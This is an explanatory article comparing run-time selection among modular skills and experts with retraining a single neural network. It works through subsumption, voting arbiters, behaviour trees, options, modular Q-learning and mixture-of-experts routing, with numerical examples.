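# Switching among learned skills at run time compared with retraining a single neural network

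## What does it mean to switch among skills instead of retraining one network?

Engineers can give an AI system several abilities by building separate parts, each able to do some of the work, and adding a mechanism that picks which part acts at a given moment. Or they can train one neural network to do everything, and retrain it when it has to do something new. Both approaches are used in robots and language models, and many systems combine them.

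A delivery robot in an office building might be able to follow a corridor, open a hinged door by its handle, and dock at its charging station. An onboard program uses the camera image and the robot's position to choose which skill to run. If the building's owner replaces a hinged door with a sliding one, the robot grips the handle and pushes, but the door stays shut.

The robot's engineers could leave the existing skills alone. If one of those skills happens to work on the new door, the program that picks skills only has to choose it. More likely none does, and the engineers train a fourth skill for sliding doors and add it to the others. Only the new skill needs training, but the program that picks skills also has to change, because something has to recognise a sliding door and start the new skill.

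Now suppose the robot runs on one network that turns camera images directly into wheel and arm movements, so there is no separate door skill to replace. The engineers collect examples of sliding doors and train the network further. If they use only those examples, training also changes the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that the robot uses to dock with its charger, and docking may get worse. If they mix in examples of corridors, hinged doors and docking, the robot is more likely to keep its old abilities, but the engineers must have kept all the old data and must train on it again.

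### The terms

A component is any part of a system that can be selected to act or compute. A skill is a component that controls behaviour over several steps, such as the robot's door-opener, a grasping routine or a stored written procedure. An expert is a sub-network that processes only the inputs sent to it. It is usually much smaller than a skill and most often sits inside one layer of a larger network. The library is the set of components available for selection. The arbiter is whatever decides which of them acts, and it can be a fixed rule, a learned function or a language model. A router is a learned arbiter that sends inputs to experts or to whole models.

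A system can have parts and still have no components in this sense. Builders of mobile robots in the early 1980s typically split control into a sequence of stages, from sensing through mapping and planning to the motors. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) objected that such a robot needs every stage before it can run at all, and that changing one stage tends to force changes in its neighbours. Every stage works all the time, so an arbiter would have nothing to choose between.

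Many learned skills are policies. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number the system receives after acting, for instance 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. The value of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

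A monolithic network shares all its parameters across all its tasks, so it has no components that can be selected or swapped separately. It can still have some specialisation, which is the degree to which different parts do different work. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites analyses in which groups of neurons in ordinary networks came to do distinct work, but also evidence that such networks tend not to reuse a sub-network for similar sub-tasks.

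End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve its final output. Retraining changes a system's behaviour by updating its weights, starting either from scratch or from its existing weights. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each approach for language models. Training from scratch is expensive and requires access to the whole original training pipeline. Continued training is cheaper but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

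Morrison and colleagues add that the computation needed for repeated full retraining grows with the square of the number of domains. If the robot's engineers add four skills one at a time and retrain on everything at each addition, they process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 skills' worth of data, compared with 4 if they train each skill once. For *n* skills, the totals are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and *n*. The gap depends on how often the engineers retrain, so they can avoid most of it by saving up their changes and retraining once.

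Training a single network on everything at once also causes interference between subtasks. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues argued that a single network that performs different subtasks on different occasions will generally learn slowly and generalise poorly, because the subtasks require conflicting changes to the same weights. Their experiment supports the claim about speed but not the one about generalisation. On a small task of telling four vowels apart, a mixture of small expert networks needed about half as many passes through the training data as a single network with roughly as many parameters, but both classified 90% of the test cases correctly.

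### Four design choices

Pfeiffer and colleagues classify modular networks by how designers build the modules, how the system selects among them, how it combines their outputs, and how the modules learn. Slightly different questions are more useful for a comparison with retraining: what a component is, how often the system selects among components, whether that selection is hard or soft, and whether the components train together or separately.

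Components range in size from a hand-written rule to a complete model, with policies, sub-networks and adapters in between. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers insert into a trained network while freezing the rest. A component's size affects how easily developers can move it to another system. They can replace one complete language model with another that accepts the same text, but an expert sub-network from the twelfth layer of a network works only with the layers around it.

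A system can select a skill once per request, as when a service sends each question to one of several models. It can also select once per skill run, as when a corridor-following skill keeps control until the robot reaches a door. Or it can select at each action, or in a language model at each token, the word or word fragment that the model handles in one step. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) measured how often experts switch in three open models that contain between 32 and 512 experts per layer and use 4 or 10 of them for any one token. They counted a switch whenever the model chose an expert outside the set then in use, and found switches at 94% to 100% of tokens.

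That rate depends on the model's design, and developers can lower it afterwards. Shen and Henderson added a small controller to each layer of one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, and trained it with a penalty for every switch. The controller keeps a set of experts in place until the expected benefit of switching justifies the penalty. The model then switched on fewer than 5% of tokens and kept up to 90% of its original accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The loss in accuracy depends on how heavily the developer penalises switching.

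Hard selection uses one or a few components, and soft selection blends the outputs of many by weight. A robot usually needs hard selection between skills, because averaging a door-opening movement with a docking movement is unlikely to achieve either. Inside a neural network, soft selection is easier to train. Ordinary training nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and this works with blending because a small change in the blend produces a small change in the output. With hard selection, a small change in the router usually leaves the same component selected, so the error doesn't show which way to adjust the router, and developers have to use indirect methods such as reinforcement learning. However, soft selection requires every component to run on every input. Many language models compromise by running only the few experts with the highest scores and blending their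 outputs. With any of these methods, a learned router can suffer collapse, in which it sends nearly everything to a few components and the rest learn little.

When components are trained separately, someone has to decide beforehand what each will do, whereas components trained together develop a division of labour during training, which may be hard for people to describe. MAD-X, an adapter system for multilingual language models that Pfeiffer and colleagues describe, separates languages from tasks. Its developers train an adapter for each language on plain text in that language. They then train another adapter for a task, such as parsing the grammar of sentences, using labelled examples in a language that has them. To parse Guaraní, for which there are no labelled examples, they keep the task adapter and swap in the Guaraní language adapter. The system can then handle a combination of language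 and task that it was not trained on.

Four systems show how differently the choices can fall.

| System | Component | How often selection happens | Hard or soft | Trained together or apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's layered robot, 1986 | Hand-written behaviour | Continuously, as the robot moves | Hard | Apart: engineers build one layer at a time, with no learning |
| Vowel classifier, 1991 | Small network | Once per input | Soft, though training pushes the weight onto one expert | Together |
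| gpt-oss-20b | Sub-network inside a layer | At every token, in each layer | In between: 4 of 32 experts, blended | Together |
| MAD-X | Adapter | Once per combination of language and task | Hard | Apart, on a frozen base network |

### Separate training and run-time selection

Training components separately is different from activating only some of them at run time, and a system can do either without the other. Mixture-of-experts language models such as gpt-oss-20b activate only some of their experts at run time, but most are trained as a single network. Training jointly adjusts the experts, the router and the layers that all tokens share to reduce the error in predicting the next token. A developer who wants such a model to know a new programming language therefore has no separate programming expert to take out and improve.

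In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested how much the experts in such a model depend on one another. They trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, of which 8 process any one token, and then kept only the 32 most relevant to a given subject. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, and neither further training nor a more elaborate way of choosing experts fixed this. This is probably because the experts had specialised in things like prepositions and punctuation, which appear in questions on any subject. They also trained a second model in which all the tokens of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Its experts had trained together too, but it lost only about 1 point under the same cut, so joint training does not by itself make the experts inseparable. Both models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may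 behave differently.

Morrison and colleagues combined run-time selection with separate training. They trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, each on its own schedule, and assembled them with a fifth expert that preserves the original model. They then trained a router with everything else frozen. The training was not fully separate, because some stages also changed layers that all the experts share, and the researchers had to average the resulting versions. Still, they can replace the code expert and then retrain only the router.

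For comparison, Morrison and colleagues also trained ordinary networks separately on the different domains and averaged their weights into one network. The merged network comes from separate training but has no components to select among. This last combination shows why evidence about one property does not carry over to the other. A mixture-of-experts model may need little compute to run because most of its experts are inactive, but that does not imply that a single expert can be updated on its own. Similarly, success in training experts separately does not show that selecting among them at every token was the reason for it.

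Engineers can also change a monolithic network's behaviour through its input, without retraining it. A language model given an instruction or a few worked examples will often do something it otherwise would not. Pfeiffer and colleagues count such prompts as a kind of module, though they warn that the method can be brittle. If the delivery robot's single network accepted text, its engineers could try telling it that the door slides to the left. Whether that helped would depend on what the network had already learned about doors. Anyone comparing the two approaches fairly therefore has to check whether retraining was necessary.

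These ideas have separate origins. According to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought that a robot's control system should consist of systems for sensing, planning and execution. Brooks instead finished a layer that avoided obstacles, left it unchanged, and added layers on top that could override it. Neural-network researchers turned to selection to address the problem of interference. Hampshire and Waibel trained experts separately on subtasks they had assigned in advance. In 1991 Jacobs and colleagues let the experts and the network that chooses among them learn the division together, so the two training methods are nearly the same age. In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formally defined skills for reinforcement learning as options, which are policies that run over a period of time and respond to events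 as they unfold. Examples include picking up an object and going to lunch. Shen and Henderson used this framework for their controller but replaced the skill with a set of experts. In the 2020s developers also began to use language models as arbiters, which read a request in ordinary words and choose a tool, a written procedure or another model to handle it.

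## How do fixed rules decide which behaviour acts?

The simplest arbiters are rules that engineers write in advance. The skills they choose among, which roboticists usually call behaviours, may be hand-written or learned, but the rules don't change with experience. Some rules rank the behaviours in a fixed order, while others compare or add up numbers that the behaviours compute at each moment.

### Layers that override one another

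Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. He listed eight levels of competence for a mobile robot, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0), through wandering and exploring, up to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7). Each level has its own layer of control, and all the layers run at the same time. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, a layer consists of small modules that send messages to one another along fixed connections, or wires. The modules share no memory, and no single module controls all the others.

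A higher layer takes over by interfering with the messages on a lower layer's wires. It can suppress a module's input, which replaces the usual message with its own, or inhibit a module's output, which blocks messages without replacing them. Both effects expire after a set time, so the lower layer regains control if the higher layer stops sending messages.

Brooks tested the design on a robot about 43 cm across, later known as Allen, which had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Level 0 treats each object the sonar detects as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. One module adds up these forces. Another, called Runaway, turns the robot and drives it away when the total is large enough, and a third halts the robot if something is directly ahead. With only Level 0 running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, and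 two people could herd it through doorways.

Level 1 makes the robot wander by picking a new heading about every ten seconds. A module called Avoid combines that heading with the force from level 0, so the robot goes roughly the intended way but steers around obstacles. Avoid's command suppresses the one from Runaway, while the halting module works as before. Level 2 makes the robot explore. After the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer inhibits wandering so that the robot stays still while it searches for a clear path. The layer then sends its own headings to Avoid in place of the random ones.

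Brooks ran the robot Allen for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room and reported no collisions, though he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He did not test another controller in the same rooms, so the test shows that the layers can work together but not whether they work better than the alternatives.

Engineers who add a layer have to understand the code below it, even though they leave that code unchanged. For example, level 1 reads the force that level 0 computes and overrides a wire inside level 0, so rewriting level 0 later could break level 1.

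### Picking one winner or taking a vote

In *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, Scheutz and Andronache distinguish competitive from cooperative selection, which correspond roughly to hard and soft selection. Subsumption is competitive because a higher layer's message replaces a lower one's, although the Avoid module does some combining itself.

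Another competitive method is winner-take-all selection. Each behaviour computes its own strength, and the strongest gets full control. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a version of this for a simulated animal that has to eat, drink, avoid predators and mate. At first, the strength of the drive to find water was 0.95 times the animal's water deficit. As a result, the animal walked past good sources of water unless it was thirsty enough for that drive to win.

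Tyrrell changed the strength of the drive to find water to 0.95 × (*d* + *d* × *s*), where *d* is the water deficit and *s* is how strongly the animal perceives or remembers water nearby. With a deficit of 0.4 and no water nearby, the strength is 0.38. The strength of the drive to reproduce is 0.30 + 0.62*m*, where *m* is the signal from a possible mate, so even a faint signal of 0.3 gives 0.49 and the animal goes after the mate. If it then comes across water with a signal of 0.8, the drive to find water rises to 0.68 and the animal goes to the water instead. This works only because Tyrrell adjusted the formulas by hand until the numbers for thirst, mating and danger were comparable.

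Winner-take-all selection ignores every behaviour except the winner, even when a slightly different action would satisfy two of them. Voting avoids this. *DAMN: A Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a voting arbiter for mobile robots. Each behaviour scores every possible steering command from −1 to +1. The arbiter multiplies each score by its behaviour's weight, adds up the results for each command, and sends the command with the highest total to the vehicle.

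Suppose a vehicle can turn left, go straight or turn right, and there is an obstacle ahead.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Goal-seeking | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

If avoidance has priority, the vehicle turns left, away from its goal. When the behaviours vote instead, it turns right, a command that neither behaviour ranked first but both scored well.

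The result depends on the weights. If avoidance has weight *w* and goal-seeking has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 1.1*w* − 0.2 for left, 1 − 2*w* for straight and 0.7 − 0.1*w* for right. Right wins when *w* is between about 0.16 and 0.75. Above that range left wins, and below it the vehicle goes straight into the obstacle. Rosenblatt ran a real system with avoidance weighted at 0.75 and at 0.9, and both times it reached its goals without hitting anything. That is encouraging, but in the example above the choice changes from right to left at exactly 0.75.

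A weighted sum also gives no behaviour a veto. Suppose engineers add two behaviours, one to follow the road and one to keep the current heading, and both score straight at 1.0 and the turns at 0. With equal weights, straight now wins with a total of 2.0, against 0.7 and 1.3 for the turns, and the vehicle hits the obstacle even though nobody changed the avoidance behaviour. For speed, DAMN instead had each behaviour propose the highest speed that met its own constraint, and the arbiter took the lowest of these, so any behaviour could slow the vehicle down.

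Averaging the behaviours' preferred steering commands is simpler than voting, but it can produce a command worse than any of them. If one behaviour steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average goes straight into the tree. The arbiter receives only each behaviour's preferred command, so it has no information that the commands in between are bad. Voting lets both behaviours give "straight" a low score. Allen had a related problem because Avoid added forces together. When a sonar error placed a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped until level 2 started a new search.

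Scheutz and Andronache describe a robot that can reach an object by moving left and then down, but is blocked if it combines the two moves into a diagonal. In their opposite case, obstacles block both single moves and only the diagonal is clear. They conclude that a robot should sometimes be able to switch between selection rules while it runs. The designer then has to write another rule for when to switch.

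The components in these systems can be learned instead of hand-written. One of DAMN's behaviours was ALVINN, a neural network trained to steer along roads from camera images. Its outputs already rated a range of possible turns, so Rosenblatt could convert these ratings into votes with little work.

### Behaviour trees and arbitration graphs

Behaviour trees became popular in video games and then spread to robotics. The leaves of the tree are actions and yes-or-no conditions, and the branching points decide which leaves run. Several times a second, the program sends a signal called a tick down from the top of the tree. Each part that receives the tick returns success, failure or "still running".

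Most trees rely on two kinds of branching point. A sequence lists steps in order. It tries each in turn, stops at the first that fails or is still running, and succeeds only if all of them succeed. A fallback lists options in order of priority. It tries each in turn, stops at the first that succeeds or is still running, and fails only if all of them fail.

The office delivery robot could use a fallback with three options:

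1. a sequence: check that the battery is low, drive to the charger, dock
2. a sequence: check that there is a closed door ahead, open it
3. follow the corridor

On an ordinary tick the battery has enough charge and there is no door, so the first two options fail and the robot follows the corridor. On the next tick, the tree checks the options again from the top. If the battery has dropped below its limit, the first option runs and the tree stops the corridor-following skill. If engineers add a skill for sliding doors, they have to decide where in the order it belongs.

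Rechecking every condition on each tick makes the robot responsive, but it causes problems when a behaviour needs different conditions for starting and continuing. For example, if the robot charges only when its battery is below 20%, it leaves the charger as soon as the battery reaches 20% and soon has to return. The designer can fix this by setting a higher limit for leaving the charger or by having the robot remember what it was doing, but must notice the problem first.

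*Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) adapts arbitration graphs from robot soccer to driving. Each behaviour in the graph has an invocation condition, which determines whether it can start, and a commitment condition, which determines whether it can continue once active. It also has a function that produces the command, such as a path for the car to follow.

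For a lane change, the invocation condition is true when a neighbouring lane has a large enough gap in the traffic. The commitment condition then stays true until the whole car is in the new lane. If the gap closes halfway through, the behaviour steers the car back, and the commitment condition stays true until the whole car is in its original lane again. A single condition that checked only for a gap could turn false while the car was straddling the line.

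The arbiters in these graphs choose using only the conditions and contain no logic specific to driving. One kind picks the highest-priority behaviour that can run, another works through a fixed order, and another picks at random. An arbiter can be an option for a higher arbiter, so engineers can, for example, group all the parking behaviours and treat them as one. A higher-priority option can interrupt a committed behaviour if the designer allows it.

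Priorities were not enough for city traffic, because neither staying in a lane nor changing lanes is always better. Orzechowski and colleagues added an arbiter that picks the option with the lowest expected cost, with a margin to stop it flipping between two similar options. They advise using it rarely, because the costs of different behaviours have to be comparable, so the developers of those behaviours can no longer work independently. A cost that mixes many aims also makes the choice hard to understand.

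They presented only early results from a simulator, and they said the arbiters are simple enough for formal verification but did not test this. Later work on arbitration graphs added checks on the commands that behaviours produce and several levels of fallback for when a command fails them.

### A controlled comparison

Tyrrell built his simulated animal to compare selection schemes under equal conditions. The score is the number of times the animal mates before it dies, which depends on both surviving and finding mates. He ran about 1,650 trials per scheme in a standard world and repeated the test in three variants, with altered perception, noisier navigation and altered movement. He also spent roughly equal time tuning each scheme.

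Tyrrell recommended a scheme that extended earlier work by Rosenblatt and Payton and resembles voting. Signals for hunger, danger and other needs pass down through a network, and no choice is made until they reach the individual actions, so an action that serves two needs can beat one that serves a single need well. He also found that adding the signals together worked worse than treating the strongest signal for an option and the strongest against it separately. Under that kind of rule, the two extra votes for going straight in the earlier example would add nothing to the first.

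Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* later tested Tyrrell's code against Edmund, a system she had helped design. Edmund uses ranked lists. At each step it picks the highest-priority drive (such as fleeing or mating) whose trigger is true, then follows only one branch below it. The table shows the average number of matings. The winner-take-all figures come from Tyrrell's runs and the others from Bryson's.

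| World | Winner-take-all | Tyrrell's network | Edmund | Tyrrell's network, scarce food | Edmund, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.44 | 8.09 | 9.12 | 4.77 | 8.17 |
| Altered perception | 3.29 | 3.61 | 4.02 | 2.46 | 3.56 |
| Noisier navigation | 6.41 | 8.16 | 9.67 | 4.56 | 10.79 |
| Altered movement | 8.78 | 13.38 | 11.23 | 12.53 | 10.74 |

Tyrrell's network beat winner-take-all selection in all four worlds, which supports his view that compromises are useful. But Edmund, which makes almost no compromises, beat the network in three of the four. Edmund's advantage was much larger when food was scarce. It was also far simpler, with 42 basic actions and sensing functions, 30 lists and sequences, and 26 thresholds, compared with 339 nodes and 264 weights in Tyrrell's network.

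Bryson concludes that a simple design that ignores some information can be better than a complicated one that uses all of it. However, her tuning weakens the comparison. She searched for good values of six thresholds over 4,400 trials, which raised Edmund's score by 25%, more than its lead over the network in any world with normal food. She left Tyrrell's network unchanged. Tyrrell warned that such comparisons are never more than fairly weak evidence. The comparisons also don't cover subsumption, which, according to Bryson, Tyrrell considered too loosely defined to count as a scheme for selecting actions.

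### What engineers have to foresee

Fixed rules need very little computation, so an arbiter that compares a few conditions or adds a few scores can run many times a second. DAMN let slow planners vote once every ten seconds while obstacle avoidance voted ten times a second. Engineers can also record which conditions were true to find out why a behaviour ran, which is easiest with a ranked list. A weighted sum is just as easy to record, but the record may not give a useful explanation when the sum has hundreds of weights.

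The main drawback of fixed rules is the work of designing them. Bryson's account of debugging Edmund shows how one correction leads to the next. Her simulated animal stayed in shelter too much, so she reduced the importance of shelter. It then explored so far that it could not find its den at night, so she added a rule that sent it towards home when it was getting lost. Separately, predatory cats kept killing it while it stood still to avoid being seen, so she added a condition that stopped it from freezing near cats. She found these problems by watching the simulation step by step, which is slower and more dangerous with a real vehicle.

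The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of behaviours. Five behaviours form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, and any pair might call for incompatible actions. Orzechowski and colleagues make a similar criticism of finite state machines, which were the usual method in automated cars at the time. Engineers using this method write explicit rules for switching between driving modes, so they have to know the conditions and effects of every behaviour. Arbitration graphs move the conditions into the behaviours themselves, which makes each one easier to write and test, but someone still has to decide which behaviour runs when the conditions for two are met.

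Unanticipated situations are harder still. When the delivery robot meets its first sliding door, the condition "closed door ahead" is true, so the tree runs the hinged-door skill. The skill fails, but the condition is still true on a later tick, so the tree runs the skill again. Unless the engineers added a count of failed attempts, the robot will keep pushing at the door.

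## How can predictions and learned values decide which skill acts?

A learned arbiter can use the delivery robot's earlier failures to open a sliding door by pushing, while a fixed rule ignores them and keeps making the robot push. The arbiter stores an estimate of the reward from running each skill in each situation, corrects the estimate after every run, and usually picks the skill with the highest estimate. Another kind of arbiter compares how accurately the skills' internal models predict what happens next.

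### Options

An option, the formal version of a skill in reinforcement learning, has three parts. The initiation set contains the states (situations) in which the option can start. The policy chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, a docking option can start only when the charger is in sight, and stops when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight. The initiation set and termination condition serve much the same purpose as the invocation and commitment conditions in arbitration graphs.

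If stopping depends only on the current state, an option can't time out, because a shut door may look the same after the robot has waited a minute as it did when the robot arrived. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow an option to depend on everything that has happened since it started.

The arbiter learns a value Q(*s*, *o*) for starting option *o* in state *s*. This is the total reward it expects from running the option and then choosing well among the options available. When the option has run for *k* steps and stopped in state *s′*, the arbiter updates its estimate:

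Q(*s*, *o*) ← Q(*s*, *o*) + α [ *r* + γᵏ max Q(*s′*, *o′*) − Q(*s*, *o*) ]

- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- *r* is the reward collected during the run, with the second step's reward multiplied by γ, the third's by γ², and so on.
- max Q(*s′*, *o′*) is the value of the best option available where the run ended. The factor γᵏ discounts it because those rewards start *k* steps later.
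- The bracket is the gap between the result of this run and the old estimate, and α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

Suppose the robot faces a sliding door, and the arbiter values the hinged-door skill at 6 and a detour at 5. Each step has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The skill pushes for three steps and stops with the door still shut, so *r* is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The highest skill value at the robot's position is still 6, so the value estimated from this run is −2.71 + 0.729 × 6, or about 1.66. With α at 0.5, the hinged-door skill's value drops from 6 to 3.83 and the robot takes the detour. With α at 0.1, the robot takes the detour after three failures. This works only if the arbiter's state description distinguishes the two kinds of door. Otherwise, failures at sliding doors also lower the skill's value at hinged ones.

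Sutton and colleagues tested the update in a simulated grid of four rooms, where a third of all moves went in a wrong direction. They wrote eight options by hand, each leading to a doorway, and let the arbiter learn when to use them. The agent reached its goal much sooner with these options than with single moves alone, even on its first attempt. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, an agent with only the doorway options did worst in the long run, because the arbiter had no option that led to the goal and the agent could reach it only by chance while moving between doorways.

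The update assumes that each option runs until it ends on its own. Once the arbiter has learned the values, it can compare the current option with the alternatives at every step and switch when another has a higher value. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting options this way never makes the expected result worse, and improves it wherever there is some chance of an interruption. In their example, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each leading to a landmark. It needs 600 steps if it visits each landmark on its route and 474 if it can switch early and cut the corners. The best route using single small movements takes 425. The proof assumes that the values are correct and that switching carries no penalty.

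The arbiter can also learn about several options from the same experience. If two options would both have driven the robot forward, one step forward is evidence about both. In the four-room grid, Sutton and colleagues' agent learned the values of the doorway options from random single moves, without running the options. Engineers who add a skill could therefore use old records of the robot's movements to estimate when it is worth running, as long as those records include the actions the new skill would take. However, a larger library can make planning slower, which is a reason not to add skills indiscriminately.

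### Adding up the values of several modules

Only one option controls the robot at a time, but some goals always apply. A delivery robot has to avoid people while it carries parcels. In modular reinforcement learning, several modules run at once, and each learns from its own reward. In state *s*, module *i* supplies a value Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) for every action *a*. The arbiter adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes such a design. It resembles Rosenblatt's voting arbiter, except that the scores are learned predictions of reward.

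Splitting a problem among modules can greatly reduce the number of states each one has to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a simulated rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 cells. The rabbit, food and wolf can each be in any cell, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. A module that tracks only the rabbit and the food has 25² = 625 states, as does one that tracks only the rabbit and the wolf.

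Researchers also use summed values to describe human behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, modelled how 25 people walked through a virtual room while following a path, avoiding obstacles and collecting targets. In their model, an object at distance *d* adds *r*γᵈ to the value of an action. They estimated *r* and γ for each module from how people walked, and reported accurate predictions across people and tasks. The sum is therefore a useful description of walking, though the brain may not compute it this way.

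The modules' values have to be on comparable scales, just as the strengths of Tyrrell's drives do. In the table below, module A's values favour the first action and module B's favour the second.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Module B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Total with A's rewards multiplied by ten | 10.2 | 6.9 |

The second action wins at first. Multiplying A's rewards by ten also multiplies its values by ten, so the first action wins, although each module still ranks the actions in the same order. The factor of ten might be deliberate if one team wrote both modules and A's goal matters more, but it is a problem if separate teams chose their units arbitrarily. Rescaling each module's values to run from 0 to 1 would remove the units, but here it would produce a tie, because it discards how much value each module loses under its less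 preferred action, which is only 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B.

No method of combining values avoids every difficulty of this kind. Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof, related to Arrow's theorem about voting, that with three or more actions, no arbiter can at once accept any set of modules, follow them when they all agree, ignore irrelevant alternatives, be unaffected by rescaling, and prevent any one module from always determining the action.

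Simpkins and Isbell gave up the last requirement by treating the arbiter as a special module that always decides. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, chooses a module instead of an action, and the agent takes that module's highest-valued action. Arbi-Q learns from a separate reward for the agent as a whole, which in the rabbit's world is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. It learns to use the wolf module when the wolf is close and the food module when it isn't.

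When the modules' rewards were comparable, Arbi-Q and the summing method reached similar average scores. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. The summing agent settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. This result is expected, because Arbi-Q never compares one module's values with another's, and multiplying all of a module's values by ten doesn't change its best action. The experiment is weaker evidence that Arbi-Q makes better choices in general, because it used one small grid and one change of scale, and the arbiter trained on the same score that the researchers used to judge the results.

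This robustness has drawbacks. Arbi-Q cannot choose a compromise that no module ranks first, such as the right turn that won the vote in Rosenblatt's design. People still have to decide how much food matters compared with safety when they write the overall reward, though they now do so in one place. The arbiter may also need to observe the full state. In the rabbit's world, its table covers all 15,625 states, but is half the size of a single learner's table because the arbiter chooses between two modules instead of four actions. If engineers add a module, they have to train the arbiter again.

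### Which policy controls the later actions?

The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. In Q-learning, a common learning method, a module updates its value for an action towards *r* + γ max Qᵢ(*s′*, *a′*), where the maximum is over the module's own values. This assumes that the module will choose every later action. The assumption is false when an arbiter chooses actions by summing the modules' values, and Russell and Zimdars found that the resulting behaviour is not the best for the agent as a whole.

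In an example from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), an agent can wait or go to one of two goals, and reaching either goal ends the task. Suppose each goal is worth 1 to its own module and nothing to the other, and γ is 0.9. Each module values waiting at 0.9, because it could collect its own reward one step later. Adding the modules' values gives 1.8 for waiting and 1 for going to either goal, so the agent waits. The 1.8 counts both rewards, even though the agent can reach only one goal. The same calculation applies at every step, so the agent waits forever.

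Russell and Zimdars fix this by training the modules with Sarsa. Each module updates its value towards *r* + γQᵢ(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the arbiter actually chose next. In the example, waiting brings no reward, so each wait lowers the value of waiting. With α at 1, the total for waiting falls from 1.8 to below 1 after six updates, and the agent goes to a goal. Russell and Zimdars showed that training modules this way leads to the best policy for the whole agent.

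However, the modules may need to observe more than their own part of the problem. Laroche and colleagues proved that if every module observes the full state, training the modules on the arbiter's choices is equivalent to training one ordinary learner. A food module that can't see the wolf can't predict when the arbiter will turn away from the food. Modules are attractive partly because each can use a smaller state space, but using one weakens this guarantee.

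Laroche and colleagues tested both methods on a simplified version of the game Ms. Pac-Man, with one module for each possible fruit and one for each of two ghosts. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, whereas a fruit module tracks only the player's 76 possible positions. The highest possible score averages 37.5. Two deep networks that learned the whole game levelled off at about 20, though they received only the total reward, not its separate parts. With γ at 0.9, modules trained as if they controlled every later action did very badly, while those trained on the arbiter's actual choices did well.

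The best score in the standard game nevertheless came from the flawed method, with γ at 0.4. At that setting, waiting between two equal goals is worth only 0.8, so the trap disappears. The modules also become short-sighted. A fruit ten steps away counts for 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001 of its value, compared with 0.35 when γ is 0.9. Heading for the nearest fruit is a decent strategy in this game, so being short-sighted does little harm. But adding random noise to the rewards hid the signal from distant fruit. The modules trained on the arbiter's choices then did better, even with 100 times as much noise variance.

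The remedy also makes the modules less independent. Their values reflect how the agent behaves with a particular arbiter and set of modules. If engineers add a module, the arbiter's choices change and the existing values become inaccurate until the modules learn again. So a module may not be reusable without further learning, even if it has its own reward and table of values.

### Choosing among stored policies

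An agent can also learn complete policies for several tasks, store them, and choose among them when a new task arrives. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced a rule for making this choice, called generalised policy improvement, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. For each action and each stored policy, the agent works out how much reward it would collect on the new task by taking that action and then following that policy. It takes the action that would collect the most reward under any stored policy, and repeats the comparison at the next step.

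If the values are correct, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy from every starting state. Its first action begins a plan worth at least as much as following any one stored policy. At each later step it can continue its current plan, and it switches only to one with at least as high a value, so each new comparison can raise the expected total but never lower it. The agent doesn't risk waiting forever, because it can follow the policy behind any of these values, whereas the summed values in the earlier example counted two plans that it could not both carry out.

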